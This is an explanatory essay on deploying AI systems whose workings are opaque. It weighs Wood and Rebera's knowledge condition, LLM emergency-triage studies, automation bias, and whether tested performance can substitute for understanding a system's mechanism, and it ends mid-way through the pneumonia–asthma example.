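# When to deploy an AI system whose workings are not understood

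## What makes an AI system opaque, and what a deployer can still know

An AI system is opaque when the people who use it, and often the people who built it, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. A bank's system may take in an applicant's income, age and address and return a risk score, while a hospital's may take in a list of symptoms and return a place in the queue. In both cases, staff can see the input and the output but very little in between. The deployer is the person or organisation that decides to use such a system and sets the limits on its use, such as a hospital, a bank, a military commander, or a company that offers its own model to the public.

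Most of this opacity comes from machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules that somebody wrote down. As Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the general architecture (such as a neural network), the learning procedure and the data, but not the final values of the system's internal parameters, which determine how it solves the problem. The bank's system correlates past applicants' details with whether they repaid, so nobody at the bank or the supplier has to decide how much a home address should count. Machine learning can find solutions this way that people would have missed, but even a developer who can see every parameter learns little about the solution from them, because the parameters interact and the patterns that matter are seldom contained in any single one.

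### Opacity in practice and in principle

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state keeps the workings to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is machine learning itself at the scale where it becomes useful. A large model sorts its inputs by mathematics that does not match the way people reason, so a skilled reader with full access can still fail to find an explanation.

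The distinction matters to a deployer because each kind of opacity has a different remedy. A supplier can end secrecy by disclosing what it knows, under contract if necessary, and a hospital can hire someone who reads code. Only research helps with the third kind. Secrecy remains common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, partly because companies are protecting trade secrets. A hospital that rents such a model therefore lacks some of the information its developer has.

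Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell but mainly distinguish between opacity in practice and opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when someone could understand it but a particular user cannot. One cause is lack of training. Another is size, since a competent engineer may know how each part works but be unable to go through all the connections. Developers who retrain a model every few weeks or months may also replace a version before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, can understand it. The underlying mathematics may not yet be known, the internal layers may have no meaning that people can identify, or the system may rewrite its own program while it runs. Wood and Rebera conclude that virtually all machine-learning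 systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

Some of the obstacles that make a system opaque "in principle" are gaps in present science, which later research may close. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining and altering its internal parts. Researchers can now extract millions of recurring internal patterns from large models, and they have traced the steps behind some specific behaviours. Many behaviours remain unexplained, though, and the finer methods need a lot of computing. Training one such tool for a model of nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the leading models are far larger. For someone deciding today whether to use a large model, opacity in principle means that nobody can yet supply a full explanation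 at any price.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Zednik takes his definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who held that a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements needed to explain it. Which elements those are depends on the person's job, so the bank's system can be clear enough for a teller but opaque to a regulator's examiner. The teller has to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on. An engineer who maintains the system has to find and change the internal variables that turn inputs into outputs. The examiner wants to establish whether the system complies with anti-discrimination law.

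Developers usually understand a system better than deployers do. Wood and Rebera think it unrealistic to expect any user to know a system as well as its developers, and give the example of a commander who knows a great deal about military science and very little about software. But developers' understanding is also limited. Computer Weekly quotes the safety report on general-purpose models, which says their behaviour is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". A hospital that deploys a system also knows the ward where it will run and which patients arrive on a Saturday night, while the supplier may know neither.

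A deployer's knowledge of a system can become outdated when the system changes. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) studies cases where a supplier updates a model and the same input starts to give a different output, but even experienced users cannot say why. There may be no usable record of the change, or the record may be too technical or out of reach when it is needed. A clinician, for example, may be free to read the update notes but have no chance to do so during acute care. Users learn over months when to trust a system and when to doubt it, and an update can make that experience misleading even if nobody on the ward has done anything, so a deployer needs to note when its knowledge of a system was obtained.

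### Four kinds of knowledge

A deployer can "understand" a system in at least four senses. The deployer may know its mechanism, meaning how it produces its outputs. The deployer may know how often it errs. The deployer may know its failure modes, which are the distinct ways it goes wrong, as opposed to single errors. And the deployer may know the severity of each kind of error, which covers how bad the consequences are, how many people they reach and whether anyone can undo them.

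Hospital triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, shows how useful the other three can be without the first. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues gave seven large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, the records of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Each model received the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and returned an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, a clinic, and whether to admit the patient. The researchers compared these answers with the triage decisions that emergency physicians had made when the patients arrived. They used the models through their public interfaces at default settings and did not need to see the models' inner workings to make the comparison.

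Counting gave them the rate of disagreement. The best raw agreement with the physicians on urgency was 61.7%. The researchers also used weighted kappa, a measure that allows for chance agreement and penalises large gaps more than small ones; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. DeepSeek came first with 0.467, and the Instant version of GPT-5 last with 0.176. (These were models of 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.)

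A tool that disagrees with a physician is not necessarily wrong, however, because a hospital that scores a tool against its own staff is comparing it with judgments that are sometimes mistaken. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to American emergency departments and estimated that staff assigned the wrong urgency level in about a third of them. Their triage identified 66% of critically ill patients.

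The Thessaloniki records also brought out failure modes, and they differed from model to model:

- On urgency, the models generally leaned towards over-triage, ranking patients as more urgent than the physicians had.
- On admission, Qwen and DeepSeek proposed three to five times as many needless admissions as they missed necessary ones. GPT-5 Instant went the other way and picked out fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians had judged in need of a bed.
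- On the choice of clinic, Claude Sonnet 4 did very well with eye patients and badly with those bound for the shock room. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and count both missed cases and false alarms, were 0.872 and 0.185.
- Some answers were unusable, for instance because they named a clinic that does not exist. The researchers had to discard 9.6% of DeepSeek's cases for such reasons, so the model that agreed best with the physicians on urgency was also the worst at filling in the form.

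A hospital that knew only the figure of 61.7% would have no idea which of these tools sends sick people home.

A deployer can judge how much harm a triage error would do without understanding the model, because the harm depends on the patient's condition, and doctors knew much about that before language models existed. Under-triage, ranking a patient as less urgent than the condition warrants, can delay care because others go first. For some conditions, doctors can estimate the harm from that delay. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (2025) cites estimates of between 0.5% and 2% mortality for each hour after symptoms begin when the wall of the aorta tears near the heart. Over-triaging a patient with a sore eye takes up a doctor's time and lengthens the queue, which is a less serious mistake.

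All this knowledge is partial. Nedos and colleagues did not follow the patients afterwards, so their figures don't measure how many would have come to harm. Opacity probably limits a deployer's knowledge of failure modes most. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, reports the concern that opacity interferes with assessing a system's risks in advance. A deployer who can inspect a rule may spot its flaw by reading it, but with an opaque system the deployer mostly learns of a failure mode when it occurs, ideally in testing.

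Still, a readable mechanism does not supply the other three kinds of knowledge. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four eligible studies of triage tools tried on real patients. All four tools ran on fixed rules or decision trees, whose logic a person can read and check. Under-triage nevertheless ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies defined it differently. None of the studies measured harm to patients directly or checked whether the tool did worse for some social groups than for others. Even in a readable system, frequent errors need not be severe. The tool with the highest rate, a Finnish symptom checker, ranked the urgency of 151 of 877 patients too low, but when its evaluators reviewed 21 critical assessments, they found no patient whose safety had suffered.

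Knowledge of error rates and failure modes also holds only for cases like those in the tests. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and the cases it handles in use. A triage tool with a good record among adults in one city may do worse in a children's hospital, or in the same city during a heatwave. One response is to set limits on use, which restrict the task, place, time or volume of a system's work, or its freedom to act, so that it handles only cases like those tested. A hospital might let a tool suggest a clinic for eye complaints but not use it for chest pain. To set that limit, the hospital needs to know that the tool is unreliable for chest pain, but not why it works well for eye complaints.

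### When nobody approves the output

A system's freedom to act should be considered separately because it determines what happens after an error that nobody foresaw. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service that uses an opaque system to spot threats on video. The system flags an unarmed man because of a quirk in its training that no user could have predicted. An officer checks the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same system were part of a weapon that selects and engages targets without human approval, the same mistake would trigger an attack. Nobody could call the weapon back if it were out of radio range.

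In the first case the error is a wrong statement on a screen, and a person who recognises it can stop it from causing harm, even without having anticipated it. Without that check, every kind of error the deployer has missed takes effect unchecked. Limits set in advance help less than one would hope, because it is hard to write a rule against a mistake nobody has thought of. For the same reason, a hospital tool that suggests a rank to a nurse carries less risk than one that reorders the queue by itself.

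Human approval does not guarantee that errors are caught. Wood and Rebera point out that the human may understand the system poorly, may be too slow (nobody can intervene in high-frequency trading trade by trade), or may trust the machine out of habit. The officer in their example catches the error because a weapon is easy to look for and there is time to look. It is harder for a nurse to notice that a plausible urgency level is wrong.

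A deployer can know a good deal about an opaque system but seldom everything, and the gaps matter more when errors are severe and no one is ready to stop them. Wood and Rebera hold that no one should deploy a system without a minimum understanding of it. This leaves open what that minimum is, and what a deployer who knows less may still do with the system.

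## The case for tying permission to the deployer's understanding

Wood and Rebera argue that, other things being equal, an opaque AI system should not be deployed. It may behave in ways its users could not predict, and they may then lose control of it or trust it too little to benefit much from it. Using it may also be negligent if they could foresee that unpredictable behaviour would be dangerous. Deployers should instead give the job to people or to a deterministic system (roughly, one that runs on fixed rules) if they can. Wood and Rebera allow exceptions when the opaque system "clearly improves outcomes", simplifies a process or gets the same result from fewer resources.

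Even then the deployer has to meet the knowledge condition, the rule that nobody may use an opaque system without enough understanding of its functioning, its likely errors and their severity. The argument for it is short:

1. An opaque system can produce outputs that nobody expected, and the danger grows if it acts without human approval.
2. Limits on use are one of the main ways to reduce that danger.
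3. Setting such limits takes at least a minimal understanding of how the system functions, what mistakes it might make and how severe they would be.
4. A deployer who lacks that understanding therefore ought not to deploy the system.

The claim that setting limits on a system requires understanding it is the most open to doubt. A hospital can cap a triage tool at fifty patients a day while knowing nothing about it, and the cap will reduce the number of errors. But to judge whether fifty is cautious, the hospital needs some idea of how severe the errors can be. Fifty is cautious if the worst outcome is a longer wait, but reckless if the tool sometimes sends people home with a torn aorta.

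What a deployer must know about "functioning" is less clear. Wood and Rebera do not expect a commander to know what a developer knows, so they can hardly be requiring a full understanding of the mechanism. There is a separate dispute over how far test results could serve instead.

The condition gives three grades of permission:

- **No minimal understanding.** The deployer ought not to deploy.
- **Some understanding, but not much.** The deployer may use the system as a last resort, under limits that reflect the gap, such as a small area, a short period or cautious decision rules. "Last resort" means that every other option is worse and would leave the deployer unable to judge well in critical decisions still to come. Before reaching that point, the deployer should look for a deterministic system, hand work to human subordinates or try to learn more about the opaque system quickly.
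- **Good understanding.** Wood and Rebera say least about this case. By implication, the deployer may use the system where it brings a clear benefit, and can fit the limits to known errors instead of using them to cover for ignorance.

### Judgment as a resource

The last-resort clause rests on the idea that a person has a limited amount of judgment to use in any stretch of time, which Wood and Rebera think people often overlook. A veteran commander may use little of it on a decision that takes a great deal from a novice. Fatigue, overload and emotional stress deplete it, and a person who has run out gets confused, misses information and does dangerous things. The remedy is to make fewer decisions or to rest, and they write that a nap is sometimes the sound operational decision.

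A deployer should consider an opaque system if they expect that, without it, present tasks will use up the judgment needed for later ones, with no chance to recover in between.

Their main example is a military commander watching an adversary mobilise aircraft and ground units, some crewed and some not. The adversary has neither declared hostilities nor attacked. The commander can handle what she sees now, but she thinks she could not also handle another type of threat, a second front, or sabotage behind her lines. Her deterministic systems cannot take over enough of the work, and everyone above and below her is equally stretched.

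She could carry on without opaque systems. If the attack widened, her decisions would get worse, perhaps without her noticing at first, and small lapses would add up to serious mistakes and deaths. Or she could hand over part of the work. Wood and Rebera list several ways to do it:

- A system could analyse some of the incoming surveillance and intelligence, leaving the decisions to people.
- A narrower system could launch interceptors by itself when preset triggers are met.
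- A fully autonomous system could run the whole targeting process, but only against incoming missiles and drones.

The commander's options differ in what an error would do. An officer may catch a wrong assessment, whereas an error by the autonomous system destroys something, though probably not a person unless the system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone. The options also differ in how much judgment she must exercise now, in choosing among them and setting their limits, and how much they save her later. She therefore has to know roughly how each system fails and be honest about how much strain she can bear. Wood and Rebera regard the assessment of strain as highly subjective and doubt that an organisation could write a general rule for it. This is why they strongly emphasise character, by which they mean honesty, self-reflection and the courage to admit a limit.

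Not every commander has these qualities. Wood and Rebera say that if someone lacks them, a superior should take the decision away by ordering the person to use or not use a system, or by making the system unavailable. They argue that a person needs good judgment to use a technical explanation or apply a rule sensibly, so more explanations and rules will not make up for its absence. Someone with little capacity for self-reflection also cannot be relied on to step aside. Superiors already do something similar when they see that a soldier is in distress and give explicit orders, which leave less room for mistakes.

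For tiredness or inexperience, which pass, the remedy is milder. The deployer should wait, if possible, until rested or better trained.

The arrangement carries over fairly well to a hospital, where a medical director can decide which wards may switch a tool on. It is a poor fit for a doctor who runs a practice alone, or for the head of a company that deploys its own model, because nobody inside the organisation has authority over them. Only a regulator or a court could take the decision away from them.

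### Knowing a system as a handler knows a dog

A deployer may understand a system adequately by being able to predict its behavior, even without understanding its mechanism. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, compares an opaque military system to a combat dog. Nobody can inspect the dog's mind to learn its reasons, but after long training together, its handler can predict what it will do in most situations and tell when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know much more about what drives dogs in general and still predict this dog's behavior less well.

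Wood's other example is his dog, Buddy. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing, including sniffing in the hope of food and sniffing because Buddy knows there is food and wants to reach it first. In the second case, Wood has to put him on the leash at once. He could tell a stranger that this kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic, but that would be of little use to someone who doesn't know how Buddy usually sniffs.

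Wood concludes that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system, while the people who deploy it need to predict what it will do given a certain input. They cannot foresee every input it will meet, but the same is true when they send a soldier into a tunnel. Wood therefore wants militaries to assign dedicated handlers to individual systems or small linked groups, and ideally to train handler and system together.

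The comparison shows that useful prediction is possible without a theory of the mechanism, but it is a weaker guide to how a deployer might learn to predict an AI system. A handler can read Buddy because his sniffing changes when he has found something, whereas an AI system may give few such signs. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, points out that people say "I don't know", hedge, and pass a problem upwards when they are unsure, and that their colleagues learn to read this. Current AI systems produce fluent text in almost the same tone whether or not it has a sound basis, and the confidence they express is only weakly related to their reliability.

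A supplier can also update a model overnight, whereas a handler keeps working with the same dog. A bank that uses one rented model on ten thousand applications a day is in a very different position from a handler with one animal. Wood's account best fits a small unit with its own stable system.

Familiarity with a system also has to include knowing when to believe it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machine and between units, and cites a diagnosis of overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system together with a bad interface. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, instead argue that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its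 output. The two accounts disagree about whether the crew trusted Aegis too much or too little, but on either one the crew didn't know when to rely on it, so a better explanation of its inner workings would probably not have helped much.

### Severity in two earlier proposals

Wood and Rebera include the severity of errors among the things a deployer must know, but they do not say how much more a deployer should understand when errors would be worse. Two earlier proposals made more use of severity.

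Leslie (2019) wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* at the Alan Turing Institute as guidance for the British public sector. He told project teams to look first at a system's context and potential impact. A model that sorts applicants at a licensing agency needs less scrutiny than one that sorts patients in an emergency department, even if the technique is the same. Teams should then prefer interpretable methods, such as decision trees, wherever these do the job. Leslie accepted that the most effective methods for images, speech and video would probably be opaque.

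Leslie required a team that still wanted a black-box model to first weigh its impacts and risks thoroughly and conclude that the use case supported it. The team also needed tools that could explain the model's outputs well enough to reduce those risks, and a plan for giving explanations to users and to the people affected. Leslie was stricter here than Wood and Rebera, since a good handler who could not give an explanation would not have satisfied him.

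*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) grades severity by the four risk classes of the European Union's AI Act and sets a tolerance for black-box models in each class.

| Class | Harm from a malfunction | Examples | Black-box models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No critical effect on people | Spam filters, farm automation | Acceptable if reliable and robust |
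| Limited | Little harm to people | AI assistants, recommendation systems | Acceptable with some evidence of how the system works |
| High | Significant harm to people | Medical diagnostics, autonomous vehicles | Avoid |
| Unacceptable | Violation of human rights | Social scoring, remote biometric identification | Do not develop; shut down if in use |

The advice to avoid black boxes in the high class has an exception for cases where one is unavoidable, because it performs better or because there is no workable alternative. In those cases, Corrêa and Mönig call for people who monitor the model and can intervene, along with continuing evaluation and audits. This is close to Wood and Rebera's exception for systems that clearly improve outcomes, and it also leaves open how good the evidence of improvement has to be.

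A scale of this kind is easy to apply, but it depends on sorting applications correctly, and the harm an application can do depends on what it is allowed to do. In 2024 it was reasonable to put AI assistants in the class where malfunctions do little harm, but Dykstra's examples from 2026 include agents allowed to revoke login credentials and block network traffic. A deployer would do better to classify each use, taking into account what the system is allowed to do, than to classify by type of product.

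### Who decides that the understanding is enough?

"Minimal" is the vaguest word in Wood and Rebera's condition. They set no threshold for it, and a deployer who wants to go ahead has the most reason to read it generously. Two proposals from 2026 would at least let other people examine the deployer's claim of understanding.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want the decision-maker to write a Personal Understanding Statement. Its central claim is that "my understanding is sufficient" for this decision. The decision-maker has to support that claim for the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and the choice to frame the decision that way. For each of these, the person should be able to do five things:

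- trace the reasoning from evidence to conclusion;
- explain it in their own words;
- predict what would follow if something changed, such as a piece of evidence turning out weaker than it looked;
- challenge it with plausible objections;
- say how it would have to be revised to support the decision.

One proposed test is to have the person defend the case without help from an AI system. Another is to give the person a plausible but flawed machine-written argument and see whether they find the flaw.

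The statement also includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how far they understand the item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. Suppose a hospital's medical director cannot say how a triage model weighs symptoms against each other. If her decision rests only on measured error rates, she can record the gap and proceed. If she also does not know how the model performs on children, and children come to her emergency department, her decision does depend on what she doesn't know. She must find out, exclude children from the tool's use, or refuse the tool. She may also rely on someone else's understanding, provided that she knows what part that understanding plays in the case and can say why she trusts that person. Barrett and colleagues call this warranted deference.

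Dykstra sets six conditions that an organisation must meet for its partial understanding of a system to count as accountable. It must state the scope of what it understands and the assumptions behind it, keep evidence that others can inspect, and assign responsibility. It must also make the remaining unknowns visible, keep its understanding up to date as the system changes, and hold it in a form that lets people intervene, audit or object. A bank that last validated its credit model in 2024 and has changed suppliers since would fail the requirement to keep its understanding up to date, however good the original work was.

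Neither proposal specifies how much understanding is enough, and perhaps no general figure exists. But both allow someone else to check the deployer's understanding. Wood and Rebera have doubts about rules but accept institutional rules as a check on intuition, so an outside reviewer seems compatible with their view. There is still little evidence that such a review would work. Barrett and colleagues drafted tests for an imaginary robotics company deciding whether to use an AI coding agent, but they have not yet tried the tests on decision-makers.

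### Can people notice what they do not understand?

The condition works only if deployers can tell which grade of understanding they have, and this is a weak point in the argument. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm, while those with a little background relied on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

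Horowitz and Kahn's result is awkward for the knowledge condition, because Wood and Rebera allow a deployer with partial understanding to go ahead with care, and people with partial understanding may be the ones who overrate the machine. The evidence is indirect, since Horowitz and Kahn measured general familiarity with AI, not knowledge of a particular system. Still, it suggests that honesty is not enough, because a person can be honest about what they understand and not realize that anything is missing.

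Training may help. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers after advice 6.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the other group. Cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly trained and tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The comparison group switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

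The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77% in practice rounds against 52%, which may partly explain why they switched less. Their skill explains less well why they took the testing into account. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI contributed, but their study design cannot prove it.

The best available reply, then, is to have someone else assess the deployer's understanding as well. A superior who knows the deployer, or a reviewer using tests like those of Barrett and colleagues, can find gaps that the deployer cannot. But superiors can have gaps too, and a commander who has never used a system is poorly placed to judge whether a subordinate understands it.

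### Setting limits while overloaded

Wood and Rebera tell a tired deployer to put off using opaque systems, but they also permit deployers whose judgment is about to fail to use them as a last resort. An exhausted commander who took both pieces of advice literally could have permission to deploy and instructions to wait.

Deciding early removes most of the conflict. In the example, the commander foresees the overload and chooses systems and limits while she can still cope. The effort she puts in then helps her make later decisions. If the attack comes without warning, she has no time for this, and it is sensible to fall back on limits that she or her superiors worked out beforehand. Wood and Rebera accept that rules and system design can support judgment in this way, but insist that neither can replace it.

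The kind of person they admire, an officer acutely aware of his or her own limits, might also rely too heavily on machines that promise greater accuracy and overlook signs of the machines' limits. Kahn and colleagues considered this possibility, but their cadets did not behave that way. However, the cadets were classifying pictures with seven or ten seconds for each, which is some pressure but far less than directing a defence after two nights without sleep. The study did not test whether self-aware commanders delegate too much when exhausted.

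### When refusal costs lives

Refusing an opaque system can be unsafe, because human triage staff also make many mistakes, and a hospital that turned down a better tool would go on making them. Wood and Rebera can answer that their default holds only when other things are equal, so it does not rule out a system that clearly improves outcomes. Leslie likewise advised teams replacing an older algorithm to measure the old one's performance as a baseline for the new one.

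It is hard to tell whether the improvement is clear. In an invented example, a health service's present triage leads to 100 avoidable deaths a year, and tests suggest that an opaque tool would reduce this to 80. Its managers think there is a one-in-twenty chance that the tool has a hidden failure mode, which would cause 500 more deaths within the year before anyone noticed. The expected number of deaths with the tool is 80 + 0.05 × 500 = 105, compared with 100 without it, so refusing the tool is slightly better. If close monitoring would expose the failure after 100 more deaths instead, the expected number falls to 80 + 0.05 × 100 = 85, and refusing the tool would lead to 15 more deaths a year on average.

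The tool and its test results are the same in both cases, but whether to deploy it depends on how bad an undiscovered error could get. Managers who have no idea of that cannot tell which case they are in. This is a good argument for requiring some understanding, but a weaker one for refusing whenever understanding is missing, because such managers know only that the present toll is 100, and not whether refusal is safer.

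Where there is time, defenders of the rule reply that the deployer should study the system first, accepting that people may die in the meantime from errors in existing practice. Emergencies are harder, because Wood and Rebera make no exception for a deployer who lacks minimal understanding, even when every other option is failing. A field hospital overwhelmed by casualties might have no triage staff left and an unfamiliar tool on a laptop. Warranted deference partly addresses this case, since a doctor there could call a colleague who knows the tool's errors and rely on that colleague's understanding to use it within narrow limits. If the doctor can't reach anyone, the rule forbids a gamble that might have saved lives. A defender could say that people who know nothing about a tool are badly placed to judge when a gamble is worthwhile, and that many people would soon invoke an exception for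 desperation.

### Loss of skill

People who hand a task to a machine may lose the ability to do it, and with it the ability to notice when the machine goes wrong. Wood and Rebera reply that they recommend relying less on opaque systems, since a deployer should delegate only when their capacity for judgment would otherwise run out. They imagine a meter of that capacity, running from 100 to 0. Someone who has delegated tasks should end the day close to 0, and anyone with plenty left delegated too early and should think about why.

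Requiring the deployer to be near exhaustion partly answers the worry about habitual delegation, but it has drawbacks. A commander who plans to finish with almost nothing left has no reserve for a surprise, and the purpose in the earlier example was to keep something back for a second front. The requirement also narrows the original permission, under which a clear improvement in outcomes was reason enough to deploy. If a bank's loan officers are not exhausted, that does not show that using a credit model was a mistake. The wider test of improved outcomes makes more sense for routine civilian uses, but then the reply about skill no longer works, because staff may use the system every day.

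Wood and Rebera concede a narrower version of the problem. If people always delegate the same task to the machine first, they will lose that particular skill even if they delegate sparingly. Reflecting on which abilities are slipping may help, and deployers' judgment may improve as their skill at the task declines. But Wood and Rebera know of no sure remedy, partly because the system that frees up the most judgment is often the one a deployer has the best reason to use.

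## Whether tested performance can replace knowledge of how a system works

People who accept the knowledge condition can disagree about what it takes to understand a system's "functioning". It may require knowledge of the system's mechanism, or only performance evidence, meaning results from tests and use that show how often, where and how badly the system errs. Deployers can get only performance evidence for most large models, so requiring knowledge of the mechanism would rule most of them out.

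### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that if good trials justify using such a drug, they can also justify using an opaque diagnostic system.

*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) makes the same argument, with statins and paracetamol as examples. Statins are a poor example because chemists found them by looking for substances that block a known step in cholesterol production. Paracetamol is a better one because pharmacologists still disagree about how it relieves pain.

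A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, on the theory that such beats lead to sudden death. A large trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

The comparison with drugs sets a high standard for testing. A drug trial measures what happens to the patients who take the drug. Many tests of AI systems, like the triage study in Thessaloniki, measure only whether the outputs match existing records, and a system can do well on such a test and still harm patients once doctors act on its outputs. Suppliers also keep updating their models, whereas a drug stays the same from year to year.

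Allen and colleagues conclude that hospitals should judge an AI system by its implementation risk, not by whether anyone can interpret it. A hospital first checks that the tool has a reasonable scientific case. It then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles on its wards, and finally weighs harms against benefits. To rate a harm, it multiplies probability, severity and uncertainty. Uncertainty is 1 divided by the hospital's confidence in its estimates, which is a number between 0 and 1. For example, a hypothetical harm with a probability of 1% and a severity of 100 points has a risk of 1 if the hospital's confidence is 1, and a risk of 5 if its confidence is 0.2.

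Allen and colleagues apply the same multiplication to benefits, which oddly makes a benefit count for more as the evidence for it gets weaker. Multiplying benefits by confidence would avoid this.

The rating puts the tool in one of three categories:

- Standard use adds no risk beyond current practice. The hospital can start at once and monitor the results.
- Innovative use departs moderately from current practice. The hospital needs approval from a research ethics committee, people who check the outputs, and a comparative study such as a randomised trial.
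- Experimental use departs significantly from current practice. The hospital needs the same approval and checks, and begins with early studies of safety.

Allen and colleagues would let language models draft discharge summaries with little oversight. For models that rank emergency patients, they want committee approval, regular human checks and comparative studies. They don't require anyone to explain how the model works in either case. Because they deliberately set no numerical boundaries between categories, a hospital eager to start using a tool could argue that it belongs in one with less oversight.

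### Reliability instead of transparency

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) gives this position a philosophical basis, which he calls computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, even if the person does not know how it produced the output. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. Durán treats reliability as a tendency, so a good record is only evidence of reliability.

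A deployer has to infer reliability from what Durán calls reliability indicators. They fall into three groups:

- Technical performance covers error rates, validation against real data and the past record of the techniques involved. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients massive overdoses, would have done badly here.
- Scientific practice covers whether the system draws on concepts and theories that the field accepts, and whether experts in the field helped to build it.
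- Social scrutiny covers whether other people have tested the system, debated its results and managed to repeat them.

Durán wants all three because accuracy alone can mislead. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from people without convictions. Given a random photograph from each group, the network had about a 95% chance of scoring the criminal's higher (an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.954). When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that its output could justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because what counts as crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any accepted theory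 of crime.

Durán reaches this verdict without inspecting the network, but judging scientific practice requires some knowledge of how a system works. He trusts BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that links known diseases, genes and medicines, more than an imaginary system that proposes a drug from data analysis alone. If both proposed the same drug, a deployer could not tell them apart by their outputs. Durán also admits that he has no general way of weighing the indicators against each other, so his theory gives no clear answer for a hospital whose tool has excellent error rates but a weak scientific basis.

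Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, extend the theory to people and AI systems working together. They cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people with AI support often did better than people alone, but on average did not beat whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. A hospital that has tested only the tool therefore doesn't know how well its nurses will do with it. The paper's indicators also include external validation, or testing a system on data from a place or time other than the one its developers used.

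### The system as an expert

Patients seldom understand their doctor's reasoning, but they are still right to rely on it. Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that this relationship can show when to accept opaque AI. She argues that people ask for transparency mainly as a sign that they can trust a system, and that society already has other ways to establish trust. Examinations and licences give patients evidence that a doctor is competent, and a medical board can withdraw the licence.

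Ross adapts three conditions for using an opaque model from the philosopher John Hardwig's work on trusting experts. The conditions are that neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale intended, that no transparent model could practically do it, and that nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available. If all three hold, the benefits of success must still exceed both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. Ross accepts that many opaque systems already in use would not meet these conditions. For instance, if a transparent model can score loan applications equally well, the bank should probably use it.

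The analogy is weakest on certification, because medical boards have long experience judging doctors and nobody has comparable experience with AI. Ross suggests that training rounds might stand in for years of practice. This seems wrong, because a model usually goes over the same examples in each round, which doesn't show how it handles new ones. Her better suggestion is to build several independent models, with different designs and different data, and see whether they agree. But models can agree on a mistake if the same pattern appears in all their data, as happened with pneumonia.

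### The pneumonia model that learned the wrong lesson from asthma

The best-known argument for inspection comes from a mid-1990s project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisited. The project's methods and data are now dated. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features.

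Researchers on the project also tried a method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. But the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide whom to admit, so a hospital that followed the rule could have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

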